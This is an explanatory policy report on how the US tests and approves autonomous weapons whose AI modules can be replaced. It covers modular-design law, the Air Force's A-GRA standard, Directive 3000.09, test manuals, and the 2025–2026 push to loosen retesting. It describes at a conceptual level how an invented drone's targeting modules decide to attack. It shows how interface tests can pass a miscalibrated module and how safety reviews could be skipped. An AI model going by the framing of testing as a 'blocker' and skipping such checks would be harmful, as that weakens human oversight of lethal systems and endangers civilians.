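# Testing and approving autonomous weapons whose AI modules can be replaced

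## How a modular autonomous weapon is built and approved

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This is roughly the definition in DoD Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department's documents have used the name Department of War since late 2025. Some autonomous weapons are decades old, such as the ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs depend on software that has learned from data, which quickly becomes outdated when, for example, an opponent disguises its vehicles or jams a radio band.

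US procurement policy directs military programs to build systems from modules, parts that can be replaced without redesigning the rest, and to let any qualified vendor supply the next version. US weapons policy directs the same programs to test changes to a fielded autonomous weapon and, in some cases, to get approval from senior officials again. A program that wants a new module every few weeks has to satisfy both policies. The dispute over how much testing and approval each replacement needs is hard to follow without knowing how such a system works inside and what officials originally approved.

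### From the sensor to the weapon

The example here is an invented uncrewed aircraft armed with two small guided missiles. An operator on the ground gives it a search area, a time window and one permitted type of target, mobile missile launchers. Within those limits, the aircraft finds and attacks launchers on its own. Its mission software has four replaceable modules (perception, tracking, planning and navigation), each from a different vendor. The airframe manufacturer also supplies the flight control software.

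A decision starts with a camera frame, which the perception module turns into a list of objects, each with a position, a type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One entry might read "launcher, 0.93". The module is a neural network. Its developers trained it on many thousands of labelled images, using a procedure that adjusted millions of internal numbers until the outputs matched the labels. Nobody wrote down the rules it uses to distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck.

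A detection from a single frame can be wrong, so the tracking module links detections over time. It predicts where each object should appear next, matches new detections to those predictions and corrects its estimates of position and speed. Most trackers do this with statistical filters that engineers write by hand and can analyse mathematically, though there are learned methods for the matching step. The example aircraft's tracker also averages the confidence scores across frames, so that a bus that looks like a launcher in just one frame does not become a target.

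The navigation module estimates where the aircraft is and which way it points. It combines satellite signals with data from inertial sensors and, when the satellite signals are jammed, compares camera images with stored maps. A conventional filter usually combines these measurements, though the image matching is often learned. Navigation errors also affect the target's estimated position. If the aircraft misjudges its heading by one degree, the estimated position of a launcher five kilometres away will be off by about 87 metres.

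The planning module chooses the route, points the sensors and decides whether to attack. Many planners combine written rules with a search through possible actions, and developers can train parts of them by trial and error in simulation. The example aircraft attacks only if the averaged score for "launcher" has stayed above 0.90 for five seconds, the estimated position error is under ten metres and no civilian vehicle is within 150 metres. The planner sends commands to the weapon-release electronics and to vehicle control, which moves the control surfaces and the throttle. Engineers normally write this last layer by hand, test it heavily and change it rarely.

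The attack rule is part of the planner, but every number it checks comes from another module. Whoever chose 0.90 had a particular perception module in mind.

### What the law means by a module

Section 4401 of Title 10 of the US Code, published in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires major defense programs to use a modular open systems approach (MOSA) "to the maximum extent practicable" if they receive approval to mature their technology or begin full development after January 1, 2019. Congress extended the requirement to other defense programs in 2021. The statute defines MOSA as a combined business and technical strategy. The design must use modular interfaces between major components, and the program must verify those interfaces. The architecture must let the program add and remove components throughout the system's life, and the strategy must comply with the rules on rights in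 technical data.

The statute defines a "modular system" as one that can run without another specific component running at the same time, can communicate across its boundaries through interfaces, and can be separated from other components and recombined with different ones. The example aircraft's perception module qualifies if it works with any tracker that reads its messages.

Section 804 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which govinfo prints in the notes to section 4401, directed the Pentagon to require three descriptions of each interface in its contracts: a machine-readable account of how values pass between components, a machine-readable definition of how the interface relates to existing standards and interfaces, and documentation of what each field means. For a confidence score, the account of values might specify that the field holds a number between 0 and 1,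 while the documentation should explain what 0.9 means. One of Section 804's tests for treating a component as modular is that it has its own line in the contract, so that the government can buy it separately.

Section 4401 requires verification that the interfaces follow widely supported standards or, if they do not, that the contractor delivered the descriptions above. The definition of MOSA does not require verification that the system behaves safely after a component has changed.

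Recent defense authorization acts, the annual laws that set military policy, have so far left this core unchanged. The amendment notes to section 4401 in Counsel Stack's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions* record only one change by the fiscal 2026 act, a corrected cross-reference in the definition of "major weapon system". Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, reports instead that section 1832 of the act strengthened the definition of MOSA by requiring non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* did propose such wording for the Senate's bill, but those notes show no such amendment, so either section 1832 is separate from the definition or the guide overstates it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization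 Act* (2025) says only that the act's emphasis on interoperability "may lead to increased requirements" for MOSA.

The House committee chairman's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark*, would have programs tailor MOSA to a system's characteristics, intended use and planned service life. It would also repeal sections 4402 and 4403, as well as section 804 of the 2021 act, which contains the rule about documenting what each field means. Unless the rewritten section 4401 keeps that rule, a contractor could have a weaker duty to explain its confidence scores. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both chambers also want to make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts, though the Senate would define them more narrowly. These rights let the government give one company's technical data to another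 for government work. A rival vendor may need that data to build a replacement.

None of this appears to be law yet. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported a House vote of 216 to 212 in July. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no step beyond the House, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cites the act by its Senate bill number.

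### A-GRA: splitting the pilot from the aircraft

The most developed public example of a modular design is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), an interface standard that the US Air Force owns. The Air Force created it for the kind of aircraft in this report's example, especially its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

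A-GRA divides the software into two parts. The Department of the Air Force's briefing slides, *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), describe them as "flight autonomy", which performs the primary flight functions and comes from the aircraft's manufacturer, and "mission autonomy", which performs the tactical and mission-level functions and comes from a separate provider. Each company builds its part to the standard, and the aircraft manufacturer then integrates the two. General Atomics' prototype, for instance, took off and landed using flight autonomy software separate from the mission software, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026).

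A-GRA standardises the boundary between these halves, so that one vendor's mission software can run on another's aircraft and the Air Force can hold a separate competition for each. *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the page on the Open Arsenal portal where the Air Force publishes the standard, promises swaps between platforms "in hours rather than months". In *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025), Col. John Dayton, who oversaw the architecture work, said that replacing an operator's interface used to take four months and now takes under five hours. That figure is for integration in the laboratory and doesn't include the time then needed to establish that the result is safe.

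A companion standard, the Agile Mission Suite architecture, covers sensors and other mission equipment. The Air Force published both standards in July 2026 and compared the companion to an app store, according to Smith (2026) in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*. The example aircraft is divided more finely than these announcements emphasize, since its mission software is also split into parts from different vendors. The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture and the Army's interoperability profiles for ground robots serve similar purposes.

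The Air Force now makes a stronger claim about what the split achieves. Its 2025 slides say that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect of new capabilities on airworthiness. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's 2026 announcement, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, says mission software can change "without impacting airworthiness". The claim has a sound engineering basis. If the flight software rejects any command that would overstress the wings or stall the aircraft, a faulty planner has fewer ways to cause a crash. But the functions that identify a launcher and decide to attack it are part of the mission software, which the Air Force wants to change quickly, and an airworthy aircraft can still mistake a bus for a launcher and attack it.

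### Six approvals under one name

An American armed aircraft like the one in the example needs several decisions from different people, who look at different evidence, although people often speak of a weapon's "certification" as if one office issued a single certificate.

| Approval | What it settles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Whether the aircraft can fly safely within stated limits | The service's airworthiness authority, an engineering office |
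| Acceptance of safety risk | Whether the hazards that remain are tolerable | The program manager for lower risks, a more senior acquisition executive for serious ones, the service's top acquisition official for high ones |
| Cybersecurity authorization | Whether the remaining risk of intrusion or tampering is tolerable | A designated senior "authorizing official" |
| Operational test | Whether typical users can carry out the mission with the system in realistic conditions | The service's test agency runs the test; for major weapons the Pentagon's operational test director approves the plan and reports on the result |
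| Legal review | Whether the weapon and its intended use comply with the law of war, treaties and US law | The service's lawyers, usually under its judge advocate general |
| Senior review | Whether an autonomous weapon meets the requirements of Directive 3000.09, among them appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Three top Pentagon officials |

Airworthiness is the narrowest of these. It protects people on the ground and in other aircraft from a machine that falls or strays, and ships and ground vehicles do not need it. The acceptance of safety risk is broader. Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, grade each by severity and likelihood, and ask an official to sign for the risks they cannot remove. Because the likelihood of software failure is hard to estimate, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, also grades software by how much control it has over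 the hazard. Software that can cause a death with no chance for anyone to intervene falls into the top class, which calls for analysis of its requirements, design and code as well as safety-specific tests. Reading a neural network's code is of limited help because the network's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training.

Operational testing differs from the rest of the list because the operational test director does not license anything. The director reports to the secretary and to Congress on whether the weapon is effective and suitable, and acquisition officials then decide whether to buy it in quantity. According to Morgan Lewis' *Defense funding and policies set for next year* (2025), the fiscal 2026 act sets up alternative test pathways in each service. These pathways combine developmental tests, which engineers run while they build, with operational tests under one set of objectives.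 Field's guide to the act cautions that fast-moving software programs have access to such pathways but are not guaranteed to use them.

The lawyers examine the weapon in its normal, intended use. For instance, they ask whether users can direct it at a specific military target. They leave the lawfulness of each attack to the commanders who order it.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, including some that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision. The example aircraft hunts launchers over a wide area and chooses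 among them itself, so it needs both approvals.

### Passing the interface test

Replacing a module "without recertification" is a goal of procurement policy. US law has no single certification for autonomous weapons that a program could repeat or skip, and the word "recertification" does not occur in section 4401. A program that says it replaced a module without recertification may mean that the airworthiness authority had nothing to reconsider, or that the cybersecurity official's existing authorization covered the new version. Neither shows whether the weapon still identifies its targets well enough. For example, in its 2026 announcement, the Air Force discussed airworthiness but did not mention the other five decisions.

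A modular design comes with a conformance test, which checks whether a module obeys the interface standard. For the example aircraft's perception module, a test rig would feed in recorded images and check that the output messages arrive on time, that every object has a type from the agreed list and a score between 0 and 1, and that positions are in the right units. This is useful because mismatched units and late messages have wrecked many integrations. But the conformance test is not one of the six approvals, and a module that labelled every bus a launcher could pass it if its messages were on time and correctly formatted.

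A replacement module can also fail in a less obvious way. Suppose that 97 of every 100 objects the old perception module scored above 0.90 as launchers were launchers. The replacement finds more launchers overall, but its scores are too high, and only 85 of every 100 objects it scores above 0.90 are launchers. The planner still attacks objects that score above 0.90, so the share of false targets among them rises from 3% to 15%, even though every message conforms to the standard.

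## What US rules require when a module changes

Only a test of the wider system would expose a perception module with inflated confidence scores. The main US rule that calls for such tests is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for testing after almost any change to a fielded autonomous weapon, but for a new senior review only if the change takes the weapon outside what officials approved.

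The directive took effect on January 25, 2023, and may already have been updated. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the order worried Democrats in Congress, who suspect the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input.

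### Testing after a change

The testing rules in Section 3 of the directive apply to every program, whatever its acquisition route and whether or not the operational test director oversees it. After a weapon completes its initial operational test, "any further changes to the system" must go through "appropriate" verification, validation, testing and evaluation to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded".

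The directive defines neither "appropriate" nor "critical safety features". A program could decide that the example aircraft's critical safety features are its flight limits and the lock on its weapon release. Tests might then find both intact even though the share of false targets had risen from 3% to 15%. Another clause of Section 3 makes that narrow reading harder to defend. It requires the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in design or environment that call for more testing, so that there is enough confidence the weapon will "continue to avoid unintended engagements". A perception module that mistakes more buses for launchers clearly affects whether the weapon can avoid them.

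Tests of changed software must also identify any new "operating states". The glossary defines an operating state as a variable or vector "reflecting the status of the system", and a state transition matrix as one that characterizes the system's ability to move from one state to another. For the example aircraft, a simple version has four states:

| From | To Search | To Track | To Attack | To Return |
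|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

Suppose a new planning module adds a fifth state, Loiter, in which the aircraft circles at a distance until civilian vehicles have left the area. The new state needs its own tailored tests. It also adds a row and a column to the matrix, and a change to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system. A planning module can also change the matrix without adding a state. For example, it might let the aircraft attack straight from Search when another aircraft supplies the target's position. One entry in the matrix would then change from No to Yes, and the aircraft would no longer have to watch the target for five seconds before attacking. In either case, the operational test director decides how much testing to order.

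A retrained perception module is harder to fit into this scheme because the aircraft can still make the same moves between states, so the table doesn't change. But if the old module led the aircraft from Track to Attack for one bus in 1,000 and the new one does so for five in 1,000, the aircraft has become more dangerous. A matrix of probabilities would show the difference. The directive's definition refers to the "ability" to move between states, which fits a yes/no table better, though it doesn't rule out probabilities. The definition of a state is just as loose. Almost any retraining will produce new states if engineers include the confidence score in the state vector, but none if they use four named modes. The rule therefore appears to require more testing when a program describes its aircraft in finer detail.

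### When officials must approve the weapon again

Under paragraphs 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a of the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if it "substantially" differs from the approved version, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". The difference can be in the system's algorithms, its intended missions, environments or targets, or the countermeasures expected from an adversary.

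The directive gives no threshold for "substantially", such as a percentage of rewritten code or a drop in accuracy, so much depends on how officials worded the first approval. A version for use in towns is outside the scope of an approval to attack mobile missile launchers in open desert, but it may be inside the scope of an approval to attack military vehicles in any terrain. Program managers who expect to replace modules often therefore have a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start.

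Each service is responsible for submitting its own weapons for review. A working group from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and joint staff offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks. There is no public record of past decisions to consult. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, and reported that it was unclear whether any had since.

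The timing of the review also fits replacement modules poorly. A substantially modified weapon must be reviewed again before formal development and before fielding. Formal development begins at a set milestone in major programs and after a preliminary design review in others, but a vendor that retrains a neural network over a weekend passes neither point. Fielding is easier to identify, because the directive defines it as making a weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use, and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Air Force could therefore fly a substantially modified version in an exercise before the second approval, but not on a combat patrol.

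Legal review has a lower threshold. Paragraph 2.9.c requires the services to ensure that lawyers review the intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it doesn't mention substantial differences. Read literally, it requires a legal review of every modification, though lawyers still have to decide whether a set of retrained weights modifies the weapon. The interface documents would give them little basis for deciding. For example, a rise in false targets could affect whether users can still direct the weapon at a specific military target, and the lawyers would learn of it only from test results.

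### The requirement to be easy to change

The same directive that requires tests of changes also requires weapons to be easy to change. Section 3 says that tests of AI-enabled systems must confirm that their autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials must verify that testers have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour discovered later. Speed improves safety because a weapon that mistakes a new model of bus for a launcher is more dangerous if the correction takes a year.

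The two requirements are compatible in principle, but testing delays the use of a fix. If a vendor corrects the bus error in two days and testing takes six weeks, commanders can spend those six weeks grounding the aircraft, restricting its use or flying a version with a known fault. Going back to an older version helps if the last update introduced the fault, but not if the cause is something new, such as a type of bus that no earlier version has encountered. The directive sets no time limit for the reprogramming or the tests.

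### Exemptions and the waiver

Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. A surveillance drone with the example aircraft's perception module could therefore receive a new version of the module every day without any test under the directive, but the directive would apply once someone armed the drone.

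Other weapons need no senior review but remain subject to the testing and legal review rules:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
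- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Replacing a module can end a weapon's exemption from senior review. If the example aircraft had originally required an operator to select each launcher, it would have been semi-autonomous and exempt. A new planner that selected launchers itself would make the aircraft an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, even if every other part stayed the same. Commanders may not make such a modification in the field without approval.

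The boundaries of these categories could change. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a new targeting module in a command post could need a review even though the command post carries no missiles. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update of the existing definitions.

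In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The directive's waiver clause covers the review requirements in paragraph 1.2.c and Section 4. It doesn't mention the testing rules in Section 3 or the separate duty of legal review, so both still apply when the senior review is waived. Congress has since passed a law on these waivers. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, explain the reasons, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver will last.

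### What the test manual and guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and requires testers to support the evaluation of changes in a fielded system's effectiveness, whether they come from "intentional model updates or model drift". Drift is a gradual loss of performance as conditions move away from the training data. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers retrain each model, and which regression tests follow to check whether retraining has broken something that worked before.

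Several of the manual's requirements apply to a replacement module that looks better when tested alone. Testers must evaluate a model together with the other models and components it works with. They must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, which prevents a vendor from tuning its module to the test. The manual also warns that training on the same data can produce different models on different runs, so repeating the training procedure exactly does not show that a vendor will get the same module again.

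Under the manual, the program manager writes the plan for maintaining the fielded system and sets the criteria in it that trigger new operational tests. One manager might require a test after every retraining, while another might require one only when accuracy on a fixed set of images falls by two percentage points. The second rule would not trigger a test of the module with inflated scores if its overall accuracy had risen.

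The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It covers the example aircraft's perception module, which learned from labelled images, but not a planner trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Section 3 of the directive still requires tests of that planner, but the manual provides no procedures for them.

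It is hard to tell whether the manual has changed since 2024. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no later entry for the manual's parent instruction as of June 2026, but the log doesn't track the manual or Directive 3000.09. It does show that the Pentagon replaced its process for setting military requirements in January 2026. The directive still cites the manual for the old process as a source of cybersecurity and resilience requirements, so at least that part of the 2023 text needed updating.

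The Pentagon's two guidebooks for developmental testers are advisory, not binding. Of the two, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) comes closest to discussing recertification by name. It advises that after a deliberate change to a fielded model, the data and the model may need to be validated again, and that programs should consider "recertification of compliance" with Directive 3000.09. For this reason, it recommends that programs keep their test teams and equipment after fielding. Because developers keep retraining models, the guidebook calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and concludes that an evaluation has to remain useful beyond the version tested. That standard is hard to meet because, according to the guidebook, no theory reliably predicts how a learned model will behave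 between the tested points.

The February guidebook misleadingly describes the two senior reviews as mandatory for all AI-enabled programs. The directive, which takes precedence over the guidebook, requires them only for autonomous weapons that aren't exempt. A logistics program that followed the guidebook would prepare for a review it doesn't need.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) offers more help to programs that want fast updates. It recommends isolating critical code from noncritical code, so that changes to the noncritical code need only "streamlined, limited" testing. Its main example of safety-critical code is flight control, but it also allows for isolating mission-critical code, which surely includes software that decides what to shoot. The lighter testing suits modules such as one that compresses video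 for the operator's archive, as long as the isolation works.

According to the guidebook, standard interfaces let testers reuse their instruments and compare competing modules, but they can also obscure growing dependencies between components, so that modules interact in unintended ways and a failure in one spreads to others. One such dependency is the planner's reliance on what 0.90 means in a particular perception module's output. The guidebook therefore recommends testing throughout the weapon's service life, with monitoring, realistic scenarios and teams that try to make the system fail. Another reason for continued testing is that many of the worst failures are too rare to appear before fielding. The guidebook acknowledges that current policy "does not always support" continuous testing.

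### Three replacements under the rules

If an opponent starts covering its launchers with a new type of netting, the vendor may retrain the perception module on images of it without changing the network's design, interface or list of object types. Section 3 requires testing, much of which can be automated. The team can run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights, including images the vendor has never seen, and compare the aircraft's resulting decisions to attack. The manual applies in full and requires testing the module together with the tracker and planner, which would reveal the inflated scores.

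The retraining may require a new senior review, even though it changes only the algorithm's learned numbers. One of the five listed changes is a change in expected countermeasures, and the module is being retrained only because of a new countermeasure. If the original approval covered camouflaged launchers in general, the program can argue that the new netting is within its scope. That argument is much weaker if the approval covered only launchers in the open. The lawyers need to know about the modification in either case, though they may have little to add if the tests show no increase in false targets.

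Another vendor's planning module uses the same interface and follows the same attack rule, but it searches for targets differently and adds the Loiter state. The new state needs tailored tests, and the operational test director may order a new test of the whole aircraft. If the vendor trained the planner by reinforcement learning, the manual's procedures don't apply.

The case for a new senior review is stronger for the new planner than for the retrained perception module. The directive requires officials to verify, before development, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and it gives "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what to examine. The planner contains most of that logic. The program could reply that officials approved the attack rule, which has not changed, rather than the code around it. That reply would be more convincing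 if the rule were in a separate component that the new vendor could not alter.

Operators also have to learn how the new planner behaves. The September guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but before flight tests, a team examined how control passed between people and software. It found 50 further safety-critical issues, including unclear handoffs, and these led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The case shows that a system can complete its required safety processes with many such problems unresolved, though one case can't show how common they are.

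If a new perception module recognises mobile air-defence radars as well as launchers, and the Air Force wants the aircraft to attack both, the intended target set changes. That requires a new senior review, unless the original approval was broad enough to include radars. It also raises a new legal question, because some radars direct air traffic at civilian airports. Testers need images of those civilian radars too, because a high score on launchers doesn't measure the risk of attacking them.

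The intended target set matters here, not the list of objects the module can recognise. If the aircraft identifies radars only to avoid them, its targets have not changed. Someone could later make radars targets by adding one word to the planner's list of permitted types. That edit would be a clearer case for senior review than the retraining that altered millions of numbers in the perception module, so the size of a change is a poor guide to which approvals it needs.

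### Statute, policy and advice

These requirements differ in legal force, and so in how easily the Pentagon can set them aside:

| Requirement | Source | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Modular design, as far as practicable | Statute (section 4401 of Title 10) | Congress |
| Initial operational test before a major program enters full production | Statute (section 4171 of Title 10) | Congress |
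| Notice to Congress of a waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Statute | Congress |
| Tests after a change | Pentagon policy (Directive 3000.09) | The Pentagon, by amending the directive |
| Legal review of a modification | Pentagon policy (Directive 3000.09 and related directives) | The Pentagon, by amending the directives |
| Senior review | Pentagon policy (Directive 3000.09) | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need |
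| Independent test data and plans for regression tests | Pentagon policy (Manual 5000.101) | The operational test director, for programs under the director's oversight |
| Lighter testing of isolated, noncritical code | Advice (September 2025 guidebook) | The program |

The law ties operational testing to the decision to buy a weapon in quantity, so it doesn't require another test for each new software version. Nearly all the rules specific to a replaced module are therefore policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A Pentagon board can also waive rules that no statute requires. The testing rules also depend heavily on the operational test director, whose office the Pentagon has cut.

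The law of war binds American forces even when the Pentagon waives its own requirements. But the United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that requires its parties to review new weapons, so the specific American duty to review a modified autonomous weapon comes mainly from the Pentagon's own directives.

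## The case for fast replacement with limited retesting

Most rules on replaced modules are Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can loosen them. They have argued for doing so since November 2025. They want programs to treat a new module as a routine update and test only what the change could affect. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reason as "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Some acquisition reformers and weapon makers also favour faster updates, for reasons that predate the current interest in AI.

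### An opponent that adapts

An unchanged module can still become less effective as the opponent adapts. The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite signals, is a well-documented case. According to a confidential assessment described by the Sun Journal, more than half of the Excalibur shells Ukraine fired in early 2023 hit their targets. Over the next several months, the figure fell below 10%, which the assessment blamed on Russian jamming. These numbers are rough because Ukraine fired far fewer of the shells later in the period and observers missed many impacts.

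Leaked US documents suggested that jamming was also causing misses by JDAM, an American guided bomb that uses satellite signals too, according to *Jamming JDAM* by the London think tank RUSI. The manufacturer supplied a patch and Ukraine kept using the bombs, according to Defence Blog's *US-made weapons in Ukraine struggle against Russian jamming*, whereas Washington stopped sending Excalibur shells. The patch was not the only difference between the two weapons, because Ukrainian gunners also disliked the time-consuming calculations and programming that Excalibur needed.

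Weapon makers also point to air defence. Lockheed Martin's chief executive, James Taiclet, told a House subcommittee that software upgrades let older systems meet newer threats, as Defense One (2023) reported. He cited Patriot, a 1970s design that shot down a Russian Kinzhal hypersonic missile in May 2023. Russia also upgrades its weapons. RUSI's *Iskander* describes reports that Patriot has become less able to stop Russia's Iskander missile, perhaps because new software helps the missile manoeuvre in its final phase, though RUSI says the causes are unclear.

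The Excalibur figures show opponents adapting over months, which is too fast for yearly upgrades but slow enough to allow some testing. Suppose the hit rate fell from 50% to 10% over six months at a steady rate, or about 6.7 percentage points a month. A patch that was ready when the jamming began, but spent six weeks in testing, would have arrived when the hit rate was about 40%. After six months of testing, it would have arrived when the rate was 10%. If an opponent could cause the same fall in six weeks, even a patch tested for only six weeks would arrive when the rate was already 10%. The case for limited retesting therefore depends heavily on how quickly opponents adapt to the module in question.

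An outdated module can also endanger civilians, because a shell that misses its target can hit them instead. In the example aircraft, false satellite signals could shift the estimated position while the navigation module still reported an error under ten metres, and the planner would then attack the wrong spot. The program has to test a new navigation module, but the old one stays in service by default. That default is hardest to defend when the vendor has fixed a known fault and crews are still flying the faulty version.

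### Competition for each module

On November 7, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, which calls for modular open systems in all acquisition strategies, as far as practicable. The accompanying implementation memorandum uses the phrase "module-level competition." According to *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026), a briefing for the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, this competition succeeds when qualified vendors can develop, test and integrate replacement modules throughout a system's life without help from the prime contractor or the original developer.

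Reformers expect competition between suppliers to improve products as well as lower prices. Jerry McGinn, a former acquisition official now at CSIS, argued this in *Multi-sourcing, MOSA, and producibility form next-level defense acquisition reform* (Breaking Defense, 2026). In the 1970s and 1980s the services split missile orders between competing suppliers, and some studies found that this cut lifetime costs by 20% and raised reliability by a similar amount. Competition between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric over fighter engines reportedly saved $2–3 billion over twenty years and doubled reliability per 1,000 flight hours.

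The engine case is the closer parallel, since two companies offered different products for the same aircraft. But engine failures are easy to count, and the buyer could reward the company whose engines had fewer. Competition improves what the buyer measures, so if the Air Force compared perception modules by how many launchers they found, a vendor could win with the overconfident module, even though it also sends the planner more false targets.

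In Hastings' summary, the memorandum judges a portfolio of programs mainly by the time from a validated need to a working capability. Secondary measures include the number of outside modules integrated without the original developer's support, and how often systems are available for missions. None of these measures whether a weapon attacks the right targets, so an aircraft that attacks buses could score well on all of them.

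The memorandum also directs the under secretary for research and engineering to validate module interfaces, so that programs can substitute components "without full system requalification" where safety permits. The under secretary must also define limits within which acquisition executives can modify systems "without complete recertification". Both phrases allow for partial testing, but the memorandum leaves it to later guidance to settle how much is enough for safety. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts, reports that guidance on module competition and rapid certification of modified systems was due within 180 days, or by early May 2026.

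Repeated testing is expensive, and the strategy cites limited capacity in laboratories and test ranges as a reason to reduce it. If the program replaced each of the example aircraft's four mission modules every two months, it would make 24 replacements a year. A six-week test of the whole aircraft for each replacement would add up to 144 weeks of testing, so one type of aircraft would need almost three test teams working all year. The program could test several replacements together, but then some finished modules would have to wait for the others.

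Testers can reasonably reuse results that a change cannot affect. For example, a new perception module that cannot command the control surfaces gives no reason to doubt earlier stall-recovery tests. The planner is harder to treat as unchanged because, although its code is the same, its decisions depend on the new module's scores. The strategy predicts that digital models and simulation will reveal defects earlier, which would leave less to retest, but it does not propose simply skipping tests in such cases. It also states that speed and volume "must not compromise" technical excellence.

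### Testing among the "blockers"

Hegseth went further in his January 9, 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It covers AI uses from office chatbots to drone swarms, so some passages affect weapons more than others.

The memorandum's most specific deadline covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from commercial AI companies. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office must arrange for the newest models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must make this "a primary procurement criterion". The deadline doesn't apply to a launcher detector that a vendor trains for one aircraft, because the detector has no public release. But it could still affect weapons indirectly, because the memorandum also starts a project to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution"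 (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it). If a program built a planning module on a frontier model, it would come under pressure to replace that model within 30 days of each release. The Pentagon's test manual excludes generative AI, so it would offer no procedures for testing the module.

The passage on modular design applies more directly to weapons. It says system architectures "must enable component replacement at commercial velocity", and program managers who buy AI must obtain interfaces and documents good enough for another company to integrate a module without the prime contractor. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) calls this a "relatively innocuous continuation" of existing policy. That is fair for the interface requirements, most of which were already law. Requiring commercial speed demands more, though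 Hegseth did not specify how many days or weeks replacing a component should take.

The memorandum's passage on "blockers" is harder to interpret. Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate blockers to data sharing, cybersecurity authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean that tests are blockers, or that the department should remove whatever slows testing down, such as long waits for a range. The words "other policies that inhibit" favour the first reading. Hegseth's speech that month, in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, is ambiguous in the same way, because he promised to blow up "barriers to" a similar list that included testing. Under either reading, the memorandum's passage makes no exception for weapons.

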